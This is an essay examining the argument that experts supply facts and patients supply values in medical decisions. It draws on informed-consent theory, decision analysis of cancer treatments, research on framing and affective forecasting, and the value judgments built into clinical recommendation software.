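# Experts Know the Facts, Laypeople Know Their Values: The Case for Deference, and What AI That Models Values Does to It

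## The argument that experts know the facts and laypeople know their values

Informed consent is the rule that nobody may treat a competent adult, or experiment on one, until that person has agreed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* defines it as voluntary, informed consent from someone with capacity, the legally recognized ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision. Consent applies to an act under a particular description, so a woman who agrees to a breast biopsy has not agreed to a mastectomy. The best-known exception is an emergency in which waiting for consent could cause irreversible harm.

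In practice the rule gives the patient a veto. A surgeon may explain, recommend and plead, but may not operate if the patient still refuses. This is deference, which means letting a person decide what happens to them even when the adviser thinks the decision is mistaken. Its opposite is paternalism, which means replacing a person's judgment with one's own, for their good, on a matter that is theirs to decide. The two lead to different outcomes only when doctor and patient disagree, so deference needs a defense only in those cases.

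A layperson's authority to overrule an expert needs explaining, because in much of life the person who knows less defers, as airline passengers do to the pilot. Yet a patient who cannot read a scan may overrule the specialist who can, and a client may reject a settlement that every lawyer involved thinks is generous. A common explanation is that the expert has only part of the knowledge the decision requires. The doctor knows what each treatment is likely to do, and the patient knows how much each result would matter to her. On this view, there is a fact-value division of labor in which the expert supplies facts about the options and the layperson supplies the values for choosing among them.

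### The argument in five premises

Set out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. A good choice needs both facts about the options and the values of the person who will live with the result.
2. The expert knows the facts better than the person does.
3. The person knows their own values better than the expert does.
4. Facts are easier to pass to the person than values are to pass to the expert.
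5. Whoever ends up with both the facts and the values should decide.

So the expert should hand over the facts, and the person should decide.

People who give this argument usually go straight from the first three premises to the conclusion, which does not follow from them. Those premises establish only that each party has knowledge the other lacks. This would equally justify a doctor who spent an hour asking a patient about her hopes and fears and then chose the treatment himself. To show that the patient should decide, the argument also needs the claim that facts are easier to communicate than values, and a principle that whoever has the relevant knowledge should decide.

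Gafni, Charles and Whelan (1998), in *The physician–patient encounter*, compared two ways of choosing a treatment. In one, the patient delegates the decision to the doctor, who acts as her "perfect agent" and must find out what she prefers. In the other, the patient keeps the decision, and the doctor must give her the technical knowledge clearly and without bias. They showed that in theory both arrangements produce the same treatment, but they favored informing the patient for practical reasons. They argued openly that moving medical information to patients, though "not easy", is easier than moving each patient's preferences to the doctor at every visit, and that better tools exist for it. They also argued that contracts rewarding doctors for informing patients are simpler to write than contracts rewarding them for discovering a patient's utility function, the economist's term for a numerical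 scale of how much a person wants each outcome.

If that is right, the patient decides because explaining the medicine to the patient is easier than conveying the patient's values to the doctor, and that could change. If doctors had an easy and accurate way to learn what a patient cares about, the same reasoning would no longer favor the patient, and if learning this became easier than explaining the medicine, the reasoning would favor the doctor. A value model, meaning an AI system's representation of what a particular person cares about, could give doctors such a way. A model that represented the person's values more accurately than the person understood them would also make the third premise false. The argument therefore offers a knowledge-based ground for deference, one that holds only because, and only while, the person knows something relevant better than others do.

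The fifth premise, that authority follows knowledge, attracts less notice, perhaps because it sounds like common sense. Even a convinced paternalist could readily accept it, adding only that the doctor is usually the one who ends up knowing enough.

### From Mill to the informative model

John Stuart Mill made a well-known early argument for the third premise in *On Liberty* (1859). He held that society should not overrule an adult in matters that concern only that adult, partly because even quite ordinary people have "means of knowledge immeasurably surpassing" anyone else's about their own feelings and circumstances. Outsiders, he argued, have to rely on general presumptions about what is good for people. These may be false, and even true ones are easy to misapply to someone whose situation the outsider doesn't know from the inside.

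Mill's claim differs from the modern premise in two ways. First, he credits people with knowledge of their circumstances as well as their feelings, and circumstances are facts. A patient knows whether anyone at home can change a dressing, which bears on the choice of operation and doesn't show up on a scan. Second, Mill was writing about the state and public opinion, neither of which has special insight into the individual's situation. In the division of labor between experts and laypeople, the expert does know a great deal that the layperson does not, so anyone who defends it has to explain why the expert's knowledge doesn't settle the decision.

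In *Models for Ethical Medicine in a Revolutionary Age* (1972), the American bioethicist Robert Veatch imagined a doctor counseling a pregnant woman who has taken thalidomide, a drug that causes severe birth defects. The doctor tells her that the odds are against a normal baby and that, speaking as a physician, this is a risk she shouldn't take. Medical training qualifies the doctor to tell her the odds, but not to decide whether she should take the risk. Veatch called this mistake "generalization of expertise," by which he meant treating competence in the technical side of a subject as competence in moral advice. He thought that no single group should have authority over what counts as a benefit or a harm.

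He rejected the idea that doctors should simply report facts, which he called the engineering model, and said that a physician who thinks he can present all the facts and leave every choice to the patient is "fooling himself". In 1972 he recommended a kind of contract instead. The patient's values set the framework, the patient keeps control of the significant choices, and the doctor makes the countless small ones within that framework. The doctor therefore has to learn the patient's values well enough to apply them daily, even though values are supposedly difficult for a patient to convey to a doctor.

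Veatch later lost confidence in that exchange. His *Abandoning Informed Consent* (1995) argued that clinicians can only guess which treatment will serve a particular patient's interests, and that they would guess better if patients chose doctors who shared their deepest values. This proposal avoids the fourth premise, since patients who cannot convey their values to a doctor could choose one who already holds them. By 2009, in his book *Patient, Heal Thyself*, Veatch wanted patients to make virtually all the critical choices. Groll (2011), in *What Health Care Providers Know*, quotes the book's central line: "The new medicine rejects the old slogan, 'Doctor knows best.'"

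As Groll reconstructs Veatch's reasoning, if doctors aim only at a patient's medical well-being, they will often recommend the wrong thing, because rational people do not usually want to maximize it at the expense of everything else in their lives. If doctors aim instead at the patient's well-being as a whole, they must also consider money, faith, family and taste, in which they have no training. Veatch added that even the narrower aim is a problem for doctors, because medicine's goals of prolonging life, curing disease, relieving suffering and preserving health can conflict, and medical expertise is not enough to determine how a given patient should trade one against another.

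Few doctors would go as far as he did. The surgeon Sherwin Nuland, in *Autonomy Amuck*, his review of the book for The New Republic, scorned its statement that physicians can at best guess what will benefit a patient, and do no better at it than an ordinary citizen. Nuland wrote that a good doctor contributes judgment, which takes years of training to acquire and which nobody can neatly hand over when it is needed. If he is right, the fourth premise is weaker than it looks. Survival rates fit on a leaflet, but much of what an experienced clinician knows may be as hard to convey as the patient's values. Nuland also noted that some patients, when offered a choice, insist that the doctor make it.

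Later writers most often argue with the version of this division that two physicians, Ezekiel and Linda Emanuel, described in *Four Models of the Physician-Patient Relationship* (1992). In their "informative" model, the doctor gives the patient all the relevant information, the patient chooses a treatment, and the doctor carries it out. The patient in this model already knows her values, and "what the patient lacks is facts." Emanuel and Emanuel contrasted this with a paternalistic model, in which the doctor relies on objective standards of benefit that both parties supposedly share. They also described a model in which the doctor helps the patient work out what her values are, and another in which the doctor tries to persuade her to adopt better ones.

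Their example is a 43-year-old woman with early breast cancer, recently divorced and newly back at work. The informative doctor tells her that overall survival is the same, about 80 percent at ten years, whether she has the breast removed or has only the lump removed and adds radiation. Removing the lump without radiation leaves a 30 to 40 percent chance that the tumor will return in the breast. The evidence for chemotherapy in her situation is mixed, and there is a trial she could join. The doctor then offers any further information she feels she needs but makes no recommendation, because that would bring in the doctor's values or the doctor's reading of hers.

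Emanuel and Emanuel thought this division of labor was the dominant ideal of their time, in both ethics and law, and a poor one. They found it even in writers who spoke of "shared decision making". David Eddy, for instance, split a medical decision into two steps, the first about empirical evidence and the second about personal preference. He told his fellow physicians that at the second step, "What matters is what Mrs. Smith thinks."

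The informative model requires patients to have fixed values and to know what they are, while the five-premise argument requires only that the patient know her values better than the doctor does. That could be true even if she is thoroughly confused about what she wants. Evidence that people are unsure of their values therefore directly weakens the informative model, but it refutes the argument's third premise only if someone else knows those values better.

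In *The ideal of shared decision making between physicians and patients*, the philosopher Dan Brock (1993) described a "facts/values division of labor" in which the physician provides the diagnosis and the prognosis under each treatment, while the patient provides her own conception of the good and selects the treatment that best fits it. "As a rough guide to practice, this is a reasonable conception," he wrote, and it will probably lead to sound decisions most of the time. But he found it too simple as an ideal. One of the challenges he set out to explore concerns the physician's role, because some writers question whether the sciences behind medicine are, or could be, free of values.

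### A singer with throat cancer

A hypothetical case shows how the two kinds of knowledge combine. A singer has cancer of the larynx. Surgery gives her a 60 percent chance of survival but takes her voice, while radiotherapy gives her a 40 percent chance and leaves her voice intact. If death counts as 0 and life with her voice as 1, life without her voice has a value *v* between them.

Decision theory scores each option by multiplying the value of every possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results:

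- Surgery: (0.6 × *v*) + (0.4 × 0) = 0.6*v*
- Radiotherapy: (0.4 × 1) + (0.6 × 0) = 0.4

Surgery is better only if 0.6*v* is greater than 0.4, that is, if *v* is above two thirds. A singer who values life without a voice at 0.9 should have surgery, which scores 0.54 against 0.40 for radiotherapy. A singer who values it at 0.5 should choose radiotherapy, because surgery scores only 0.30.

The number *v* comes from comparing certain survival without a voice to a gamble in which the singer either keeps both her life and her voice or dies. It is the chance of keeping both at which she would find the two options equally attractive. If *v* is two thirds, the highest risk of death she would accept to go on singing is one in three. Choosing a treatment requires both the survival rates, which the doctor supplies, and *v*, which the singer supplies.

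The case also shows how much the argument depends on the fourth premise. Suppose her true *v* is 0.5, so that radiotherapy is the right choice. If the doctor decides and wrongly takes her *v* to be 0.8, he will operate, and she will get an option worth 0.30 instead of one worth 0.40. If she decides but wrongly believes that radiotherapy offers a 25 percent chance of survival, she will also choose the operation and lose just as much. This argument's only reason for letting her decide, then, is that it is easier to convey two percentages accurately to her than to convey to him how much singing matters to her.

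McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1981), in *Speech and survival*, studied a real case of this trade-off, in cancer that had immobilized the vocal cords without spreading to adjacent structures. Three-year survival was then about 60 percent with removal of the larynx and 30 to 40 percent with radiation, which left patients with normal or nearly normal speech. If survival with radiation is 30 percent rather than 40, the threshold for *v* falls from two thirds to one half, so the right treatment for a patient whose *v* lies between the two depends on which survival figure is correct. The researchers interviewed 37 healthy volunteers (12 firefighters and 25 business executives) and used expected utility theory, the method of the singer's calculation, to work out which treatment suited each one's preferences. About 20 percent would have chosen radiation to keep their voices.

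A policy of operating on everyone would thus have gone against the preferences of about one volunteer in five and suited the rest without a doctor asking them anything. In a sample like this one, a person's private knowledge changes the decision in a minority of cases, and the whole benefit of consulting people comes from those cases.

The study was small, and its subjects were imagining an illness they did not have. In *Speech and Survival*, a letter to the journal, Wise, Fried and colleagues called this a serious flaw that limited any generalization to people with the disease. Treatment has also changed. Chemotherapy combined with radiation now cures advanced laryngeal cancer at rates similar to those of surgery, according to Fung, Lyden and colleagues in *Voice and swallowing outcomes of an organ-preservation trial for advanced laryngeal cancer*. They also report that, in an earlier national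 trial, patients who kept the larynx had better self-reported quality of life than long-term survivors of its removal, but did not rate their own speech as better. The singer's figures are therefore out of date, and "voice kept" is a simplification. If survival were equal, the threshold for *v* would rise to 1, and on these assumptions the facts alone would settle the choice for anyone who preferred to keep their voice. Her values matter because the treatment that is better for survival is worse for something else.

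### Being the best judge and having the right to decide

The argument supports the claim that people, once informed, are the best judges of which option is best for them. This is a claim about knowledge, and it is easy to confuse with the claim that they have the right to decide. Mill makes both claims within a page. After the passage on means of knowledge, he allows that others may offer a man advice and even press it on him, "but he himself is the final judge." A final judge's decision stands whether or not it is correct, like a supreme court's ruling. Mill plainly expects some of these decisions to be wrong, since he goes on to discuss the errors that people will commit against advice and warning.

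Veatch also relies on both claims. Groll accepts that competent patients have a right to make decisions about their own care, and disputes only Veatch's view of how little doctors know about what is good for their patients.

The singer's case shows the difference between deferring to her because she knows best and deferring to her because she has a right to decide. Suppose that her *v* is 0.5 and she has told her doctor as much for months, but on the day she panics and signs the form for surgery. The doctor asks whether her feelings about losing her voice have changed, and they have not. By her own values she is choosing the worse treatment, and the doctor knows it. If the only reason to defer to her was that she knew best, that reason no longer applies, and under the principle that authority follows knowledge, the doctor should decide. If she has a right to decide, her signature still counts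 even though the doctor knows better.

A person can also be the best judge of something without having the right to decide it. A taxpayer may be the best judge of what a tax costs her, but that doesn't give her the right to decide whether to pay it. Showing that someone else can estimate the singer's *v* more accurately than she can would refute the claim that she is the best judge, but it wouldn't settle whether the choice is hers.

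## Whether advice can be separated into facts and values

Hardly anyone disputes the argument's first premise, that a good choice needs both facts and values. The problem is the assumption, usually made alongside it, that the expert supplies value-free facts and the layperson supplies all the values. If the facts already contain judgments about what matters, a patient who weighs them is partly using someone else's values, probably without knowing it.

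### Where values enter the expert's side

Someone has to decide which outcomes to measure and report. These figures for lung cancer come from an experiment on how people choose between treatments:

| Of 100 patients | Survive the treatment | Alive after one year | Alive after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 90 | 68 | 34 |
| Radiation | 100 | 77 | 22 |

Surgery gives a patient a better chance of surviving five years, and radiation gives her a better chance of surviving one year. A doctor who mentions only one of these facts tells her nothing false, but decides for her whether one-year or five-year survival matters more.

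Some patients would choose differently from their doctors. McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1978) interviewed people with operable lung cancer and found them quite averse to any risk of immediate death. Once these attitudes were combined with the survival data, radiation was the better plan for several of the patients, even though surgery may offer better survival at five years. Pauker and McNeil (1981) argued more generally that five-year survival and life expectancy both ignore patients' preferences. Life expectancy includes every year of survival, which can make it look neutral, but it weights those years equally and so doesn't reflect the preferences of someone who dreads dying on the operating table.

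Values also affect how much evidence is enough to accept a hypothesis. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that it is probable enough. How probable it must be "will depend on how serious a mistake would be." People rightly demand much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. The philosopher Carl Hempel later called the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

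Whether a woman should have a biopsy depends on both her probability of having cancer and how bad she thinks each possible mistake would be. Suppose her probability after a scan is *p*, and she considers a missed cancer *M* units bad and an unnecessary biopsy *B* units bad. A biopsy is the better choice when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *B*, or when *p* is above *B* / (*B* + *M*). If she thinks a missed cancer is nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, her threshold is 10 percent. If she thinks it is three times as bad, her threshold is 25 percent. At a probability of 15 percent, she should have the biopsy in the first case but not in the second, so anyone who writes only "biopsy recommended" in her report is relying on somebody's judgment of how the two harms compare.

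One remedy is to report the probability and let the patient apply her own threshold. Rudner anticipated this and replied that a scientist who reports a probability of *p* has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is *p*, which takes the same kind of judgment. But a doctor who is unsure whether a risk is 10 or 15 percent can give the range, and any remaining value judgment may be too small to affect the choice. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* (2012), agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed, though she defends his conclusion for scientists who advise on policy.

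Douglas's better answer, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), is that scientists take inductive risks long before they have a probability to report, when they choose a method, classify data and interpret results. In animal studies of dioxins, a group of widespread pollutants, some of the unexposed animals get cancer too, so researchers must decide how large a difference between the groups counts as an effect. For a given experiment, a stricter standard produces fewer false alarms but misses more real harms, and a laxer one does the reverse.

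Other philosophers, including Richard Jeffrey and Ernan McMullin, held that the people who use the science should weigh the consequences of error. Douglas objects that users cannot weigh risks they never see. But she accepts Hempel's view that a value judgment is never evidence that a hypothesis is true, and she does not argue that the conventional standards have worked badly. A patient reading a survival rate has no particular reason to think it wrong, but can't tell which mistakes the researchers most wanted to avoid.

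The expert's vocabulary can contain values too. Brock noted that many people regard the concepts of health and disease, and of the normal and the pathological, as value-laden. Psychiatrists once classed homosexuality as a disorder, and Fileva, in *What Do Experts Know?* (2022), argues that this was never simply a medical verdict, no matter how many in the profession agreed with it. Experts may agree because they share the same values, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are agreeing about a fact. Fileva also gives a more routine example: laboratories may set different normal ranges for thyroid-stimulating hormone, so one laboratory could class a patient as abnormal and another could class the same patient as healthy.

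Finally, the expert usually decides which options to mention. A surgeon who regards a 40 percent chance of survival as unacceptable might never tell the singer with throat cancer about radiotherapy. The singer could know exactly how much her voice matters to her and still have no chance to act on it. This is one reason consent law has rules about which alternatives a doctor must disclose.

### The same figures in two wordings

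Even when the expert has settled on the options and the figures, the wording can change the choice, which psychologists call a framing effect. McNeil and colleagues (1982), in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, asked 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 424 physicians and 491 graduate students to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Everyone chose using both cumulative survival figures, like those in the table above, and life expectancy. Only some groups saw the names of the treatments, and some read about the chance of living, others the chance of dying. In all three populations, surgery was substantially more attractive when the researchers named the treatments, gave life expectancy rather than cumulative survival, or described the chance of living rather than dying.

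In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, Tversky and Kahneman (1986) report how wording affected people's choice between surgery and radiation. One version said that 90 of 100 surgical patients live through the postoperative period, and the other said that 10 die during surgery or that period. Of the 247 people who read the survival version, 18 percent chose radiation, compared with 44 percent of the 336 who read the mortality version. Tversky and Kahneman attribute the difference to a feeling that cutting the risk of immediate death from 10 percent to zero is a bigger gain than raising survival from 90 percent to 100 percent. The wording affected experienced physicians as much as clinic patients.

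In *Numbers do not add up!*, Macchi and Zulato (2021) cite a smaller gap from the same experiment, equivalent to 25 percent versus 42 percent choosing radiation. Tversky and Kahneman's figures cover only 583 of the 1,153 participants, which may explain the difference.

Macchi and Zulato also doubt the usual explanation. The mortality version gives 10 deaths from surgery during treatment, 32 by the end of the first year and 66 by the end of five years. Each number includes the one before it, but some readers added them up and got 108 deaths among 100 patients. When Macchi and Zulato gave the original wording to 150 students, 81 percent chose surgery in the survival version and 20 percent in the mortality version. They then tested 180 more students, some of whom read a mortality version with "22 more" deaths by one year and "34 more" by five. The gap disappeared with that change, as 73 percent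 chose surgery in one version and 71 percent in the other. In a third study, 52 percent of those who read the original mortality wording thought the numbers were wrong, compared with about 11 percent of those who read clearer versions.

If they are right, much of this effect comes from bad arithmetic, and a careful adviser can remove that part without favoring either treatment. That weakens the claim that every wording pushes the patient one way or the other. But better arithmetic would not remove the effects of naming the treatments or of switching to life expectancy, and an adviser still has to choose whether to do each. The result also casts some doubt on the argument's fourth premise, that facts are relatively easy to pass on, because Macchi and Zulato's first sample included students of medicine and of statistics, and the original wording shifted their choices too.

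### Groll's patient and his toe

Since facts and values can mix in advice, it helps to know which of them a doctor and patient disagree about. Groll classifies these disagreements using a patient he calls Horace Johnson, a forty-year-old man with diabetes and a gangrenous little toe. Mr. Johnson's doctor believes he could die unless she amputates the toe. He refuses, and a psychiatrist finds him eccentric but competent. Groll imagines several reasons for the refusal.

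Suppose Mr. Johnson thinks that amputation won't work and that he will recover without it. He and his doctor then share an end, getting rid of the gangrene, but disagree about the means. Doctors can settle this dispute by citing studies of amputation and explaining why it works. They could do so even if he trusted a diet of raw vegetables that nobody has tested on gangrene, because what they know about vegetables and the human body shows that the diet would fail.

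Now suppose he would rather die with ten toes than live with nine. He may accept every medical claim his doctor makes and still disagree with the doctor about what matters more. No study could show that a longer life is worth more than a toe.

A religious refusal of treatment may rest on a belief that evidence can test or on one that it can't. If Mr. Johnson believes that God generally cures gangrene like his, anyone can check whether people with advanced gangrene tend to recover without amputation. If he believes only that God will cure him, statistics about other patients can't refute his belief, even though he and his doctor want the same result.

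| | Medicine can settle it | Medicine cannot settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Dispute about means | "Amputation won't work"; "God generally cures this" | "God will cure me" |
| Dispute about ends | No cases | "I would rather die with ten toes" |

The taxonomy supports much of the division of labor. Once a patient has chosen an end, such as less pain or playing the trumpet again, the doctor can often claim to know the best way to reach it. But sorting real disputes is harder than the table makes it look, because people can use the same word for different ends. Groll describes a patient who wants a surgeon to remove her healthy leg because she feels she is a legless person in the wrong body. She and her doctor both say they want her to be as healthy as possible, but they disagree about what health is.

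Groll uses the taxonomy against Veatch, who held that doctors can rarely know what is best for their patients. Groll thinks Veatch confuses lacking special expertise with lacking knowledge. Medical training doesn't make a doctor an expert on whether a toe is worth dying for, but she can still know, as any sensible person can, that Mr. Johnson is making a terrible mistake. However, she lacks the authority to present that opinion as medicine. Groll thinks she should still try to change Mr. Johnson's mind, while making clear when she is speaking as a medical expert and when as someone responsible for his welfare. She might also ask a friend, relative or priest to talk to him.

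This is convincing about the toe but less helpful with the singer, since sensible people disagree about how much risk of death a voice is worth. It also doesn't refute the argument's third premise, that people know their own values, and Mr. Johnson may know his perfectly well. Groll instead challenges the first premise by arguing that a person's values can be a poor guide to what is good for him, so a choice could fit the facts and the patient's values and still be a bad one.

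### Stating the assumptions

A more sweeping objection is that nobody can sort clinical reasoning into facts and values. A doctor advising a frail man about surgery draws on physiology, trial results, her impression of how he is coping and her sense of what is right, and she may be unable to tell which of these decided her recommendation. If so, some paternalism is unavoidable, and the patient has to trust her judgment as a whole.

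That goes too far, because facts and values can be partly separated even when they are mixed. Fileva distinguishes values that belong to a field from values that experts bring in from outside. Physicists, as physicists, must put evidence above elegance, but nothing in oncology requires a patient to put avoiding a recurrence above everything else. In her example, chemotherapy would cut Ana's chance of recurrence by 10 percent but would make her ill and cause her to miss several months of work. Even if every oncologist recommended it, their agreement would reflect expertise about the risks and benefits, not about whether Ana should accept them.

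Fileva therefore advises laypeople to separate the descriptive part of an expert's opinion from the rest. She cites a study suggesting that this can work, in which the economist Victor Fuchs found that his colleagues broadly agreed on factual questions and split almost evenly on value-laden ones. But her advice works only to the extent that the descriptive part is free of outside values, and Douglas gives reasons to doubt that it always is.

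Advisers can go further by stating their assumptions and showing how the advice changes under different ones. Rudner recommended something similar when he wrote that objectivity requires precision about the value judgments an inquiry makes and those it might have made. The singer's doctor could easily do this. If experts disagree about whether radiotherapy offers her a 40 or a 30 percent chance of survival, the best treatment changes only if she values life without her voice between one half and two thirds as much as life with it. If she falls in that range, the doctor can tell her that her best treatment depends on an expert's judgment.

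This method has practical limits. Ten yes-or-no assumptions have 1,024 possible combinations, so someone has to choose the few worth showing. The method also can't recover data that nobody recorded. If the researchers in a trial never asked patients about their speech, a singer can't learn from any later analysis of that trial how the treatment affected speech, which is what she most wants to know.

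### When software ranks the treatments

Software that recommends treatments raises the same problem, and a single choice of values built into it can govern the advice given to every patient. McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best?*, examined Watson for Oncology, which IBM was then marketing to cancer doctors. Oncologists at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York had trained it. It took clinical details from a patient's record, searched the medical literature and sorted treatments into green (recommended), amber (worth considering) and red (not recommended).

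McDougall objected that the ranking served a single goal, maximizing lifespan, regardless of what the patient wanted. The system presented its outcome statistics as disease-free survival, a slightly different goal because it counts a relapse as a failure even if the patient lives for years afterward. She also worried that doctors and patients would not notice the value judgment in the ranking and would think the computer had simply found the right answer.

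One reply is that a ranking is only advice, so the doctor and patient can still discuss it, bring in her values and choose an option marked amber. McDougall rejected this, arguing that a patient's values should drive the ranking rather than come in afterward as a reaction to it. Whether the software has decided anything for the patient seems to depend on what she can see. The singer is free to reorder a list headed "ranked by length of life." If the same list is headed "recommended," with surgery in green, it already contains a value judgment that she may not realize she can dispute.

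McDougall's remedy is "value-flexible" design, in which the user's values determine the order. For the singer, the arithmetic is simple once the software has the value she assigns to life without her voice. Software that reads scans could show the probability of cancer, or apply the patient's own threshold for a biopsy, instead of applying a standard threshold without disclosing it.

Getting the patient's number is harder, because the wording of the question may affect her answer, and a patient with no settled preference still needs a default that someone else has chosen. Designers may also not know every value they have built in, and a setting labeled "patient's priorities" will not correct the ones they don't know about. Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025) reports Isaac Kohane's view that the deeper ethical issue arises when human feedback teaches a system how to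 respond and whose perspective to put first, which could be that of physicians, hospital administrators or insurers.

Testing can reveal such preferences. *Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels* describes a proposal to test clinical systems on a library of cases whose answers depend on values and to publish the results as a label. A label might show that a system tends to side with most insurers against most patients. This would help a hospital choose a system, but it could not show what any particular patient wants.

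The division between expert facts and lay values is therefore still useful as an approximation. It works well when the patient's goal is clear, researchers have measured the outcomes she cares about, and reasonable changes in the expert's assumptions wouldn't change the best option. Many ordinary decisions probably meet these conditions. When a decision doesn't, experts have already made part of it for the patient, and she can make that part herself only if someone tells her what it is.

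## How well people know their own values

The argument's third premise is that the patient knows her own values better than the doctor does. Psychologists have found many ways in which people misjudge themselves, but their studies measure different things. Wrongly predicting one's mood after an operation is a mistake, but a man who refuses a ventilator in January and accepts one in June may simply have changed his mind.

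### Four meanings of "my values"

A person's values can mean what that person would choose now. For the singer with throat cancer, this is the consent form she would sign if the doctor put both forms in front of her today. She can hardly be wrong about a choice while she is making it, because she settles what the choice is by making it. But she can misjudge what she will choose tomorrow, misremember what she chose last week, and make choices that contradict each other.

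It can also mean how she would feel living with the result. She is wrong in this sense if she expects losing her voice to make her miserable but is cheerful a year later, or the reverse. Researchers can test such predictions against what people later report.

In a third sense, a person's values are what she would endorse after informed reflection. She is wrong about them if the preference she states now would change if she had accurate information, enough time and a calm mind. Nobody reflects under perfect conditions, so researchers can't observe this directly and instead study what changes people's preferences.

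Finally, the singer's values can be the commitments that organize her life. In *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* (2020), the philosopher David Enoch says deep commitments are fairly stable over time, give structure to a life, and express what the person finds valuable. If the singer told everyone that music came first but had turned down every tour for thirty years to stay near her children, she would be wrong about her commitments, and an old friend might notice this before she did.

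The five-premise argument depends on the third or fourth meaning. A treatment suits the singer if it fits what she would stand by, and a value of *v* that she would drop after an hour's thought is a poor guide to what she would stand by. Most experiments test how well people know their values in the first or second meaning, so the results count against the premise only if mistakes of those kinds carry over to the third or fourth.

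### Predicting one's own feelings

Psychologists call predictions of one's own emotions affective forecasts. In *Affective Forecasting*, Wilson and Gilbert (2005) describe an "impact bias," a tendency to overestimate how strong an emotional reaction will be and how long it will last. One cause is that people think about the event and forget everything else that will occupy them. Another is that they don't foresee how quickly they will make sense of what has happened, which speeds their recovery, especially from bad events.

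In *Immune Neglect*, Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998) asked psychology students at the University of Texas to rate their general happiness from 1 to 7. The 194 students who had never been through a breakup predicted that they would be at 3.89 two months after one. The 36 who had broken up with someone within the past two months reported 5.42, about the same as the first group's current happiness of 5.27. Students were more accurate about good news. Those without a partner expected to be at 5.79 six months into a relationship, and students in fairly new relationships reported 5.91.

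In a second study, 33 assistant professors predicted how happy they would be in the five years after being denied tenure, and their forecasts were again too gloomy. But only seven people who had recently been denied tenure replied. Both studies also compared one group's forecasts with a different group's experience. In the first study, some of the students may have ended their relationships themselves.

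Healthy people make similar mistakes about illness. *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2005) compared 49 people with kidney failure, who needed a machine to filter their blood three times a week, with 49 healthy people of similar age, sex, race and education. For a week, handheld computers beeped at random times and asked participants to rate their mood from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant). The patients averaged 0.70 and the healthy group 0.83, a difference that could easily be chance. When the healthy group imagined life on dialysis, they predicted an average of −0.4, according to *Affective forecasting* (2022), a review by the Happier Lives Institute, a well-being research organization. This table shows the review's figures for chronic illness.

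| Situation | Scale | Predicted by people outside it | Reported by people in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent breakup | 1 to 7 | 3.89 | 5.42 |
| Refusal of tenure, first five years | 1 to 7 | 3.42 | 4.71 |
| Dialysis | −2 to 2 | −0.4 | 0.7 |
| Chronic illness, such as diabetes or epilepsy | 1 to 9 | 3.9 | 5.9 |

Patients may exaggerate how well they are doing or use the scales differently. *What underlies the difference between self-reported health and disability after stroke?* cites interviews with 153 people with disabilities, in which 54.3 percent of those with moderate to serious disabilities said their quality of life was good or excellent. A skeptic might suspect that they meant good for someone with a disability. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* reviews this explanation and concludes that it can't account for most of the gap. The dialysis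 study also makes it less likely, because rating one's mood at this moment leaves less room for exaggeration than rating one's whole life, though only 35 percent of the eligible patients agreed to take part.

Another objection is that people may misread the question. In *Accuracy and Artifact* (2012), Levine, Lench and colleagues suspected that people asked "how happy will you be in general after a breakup?" instead predict how they will feel about the breakup. On this view, people predict the intensity of their feelings about an event quite well. Wilson and Gilbert replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013) that Levine's group had left out contrary studies and miscoded others. The misreading objection applies less to the dialysis result, because Riis and colleagues asked people what share of a week they would spend in each of five moods, which is hard to mistake for a question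 about kidney failure. Levine's group also allowed that people may overestimate how long their feelings last, which is the more important error for a permanent condition.

Recent work suggests that people do better in ordinary life. In *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life* (Moeck, Grewal and colleagues, 2026), 209 people predicted each evening how they would feel the next day, on scales from 0 to 100. Their predictions exceeded the ratings they gave during that day by about 3 points for positive feelings and 6 for negative ones. Predictions of negative feelings over a whole week were 16 points too high. People could also tell better days from worse ones, though only roughly. A forecast 10 points above a person's usual level went with a day about 2.6 points above it. In a second study, 69 people each morning named the event they were least looking forward to, and their forecasting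 errors were again small.

Someone who exaggerates every feeling equally will still choose well, because choosing only requires ranking the options correctly. But the singer might exaggerate her feelings about one option and not the other, because she knows what life with a voice is like and has to imagine life without one. Moeck's volunteers were predicting how they would feel on ordinary days, so we can infer little about her from their success.

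### Being wrong about feelings and wrong about what matters

Even if the singer is wrong about how she would feel, she may still know her values, because people care about more than how they feel.

The best evidence comes from people with a colostomy, an operation that redirects the bowel through an opening in the abdomen so that waste collects in a bag. In *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility*, Loewenstein and Ubel (2008) describe asking such patients to imagine they had 120 months to live and to say how many they would give up to spend the rest with normal bowel function. The median answer was 18. If 102 months without a colostomy are worth 120 with one, life with a colostomy is worth 0.85 on the singer's scale. The patients were willing to make this trade even though they knew the condition from experience and reported near-normal moods. Loewenstein and Ubel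 point to things that matter to people but hardly affect their happiness, such as meaning and the ability to do things, including things they never get around to doing.

In *Happily Hopeless*, Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues followed colostomy patients for six months after surgery. They expected patients with permanent colostomies to adapt better than those whose colostomies might be reversed. The Happier Lives Institute reports that the patients with reversible colostomies were indeed less satisfied with their lives. If only future feelings mattered, a patient should ask her surgeon to make the colostomy permanent. Hardly anyone would, and it would be strange to call that a failure to know one's own values.

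This reply is only partly right, because a mistaken forecast can also lead people to overstate how much something matters to them. The dialysis patients predicted that their mood would have averaged 1.2 on the scale if their kidneys had never failed, well above what healthy people reported. According to the Happier Lives Institute, people waiting for a kidney transplant expected their quality of life to rise by about 25 points out of 100, but a year later they reported a rise of 15. If colostomy patients make the same mistake, they would be trading some of those 18 months for happiness they would not gain.

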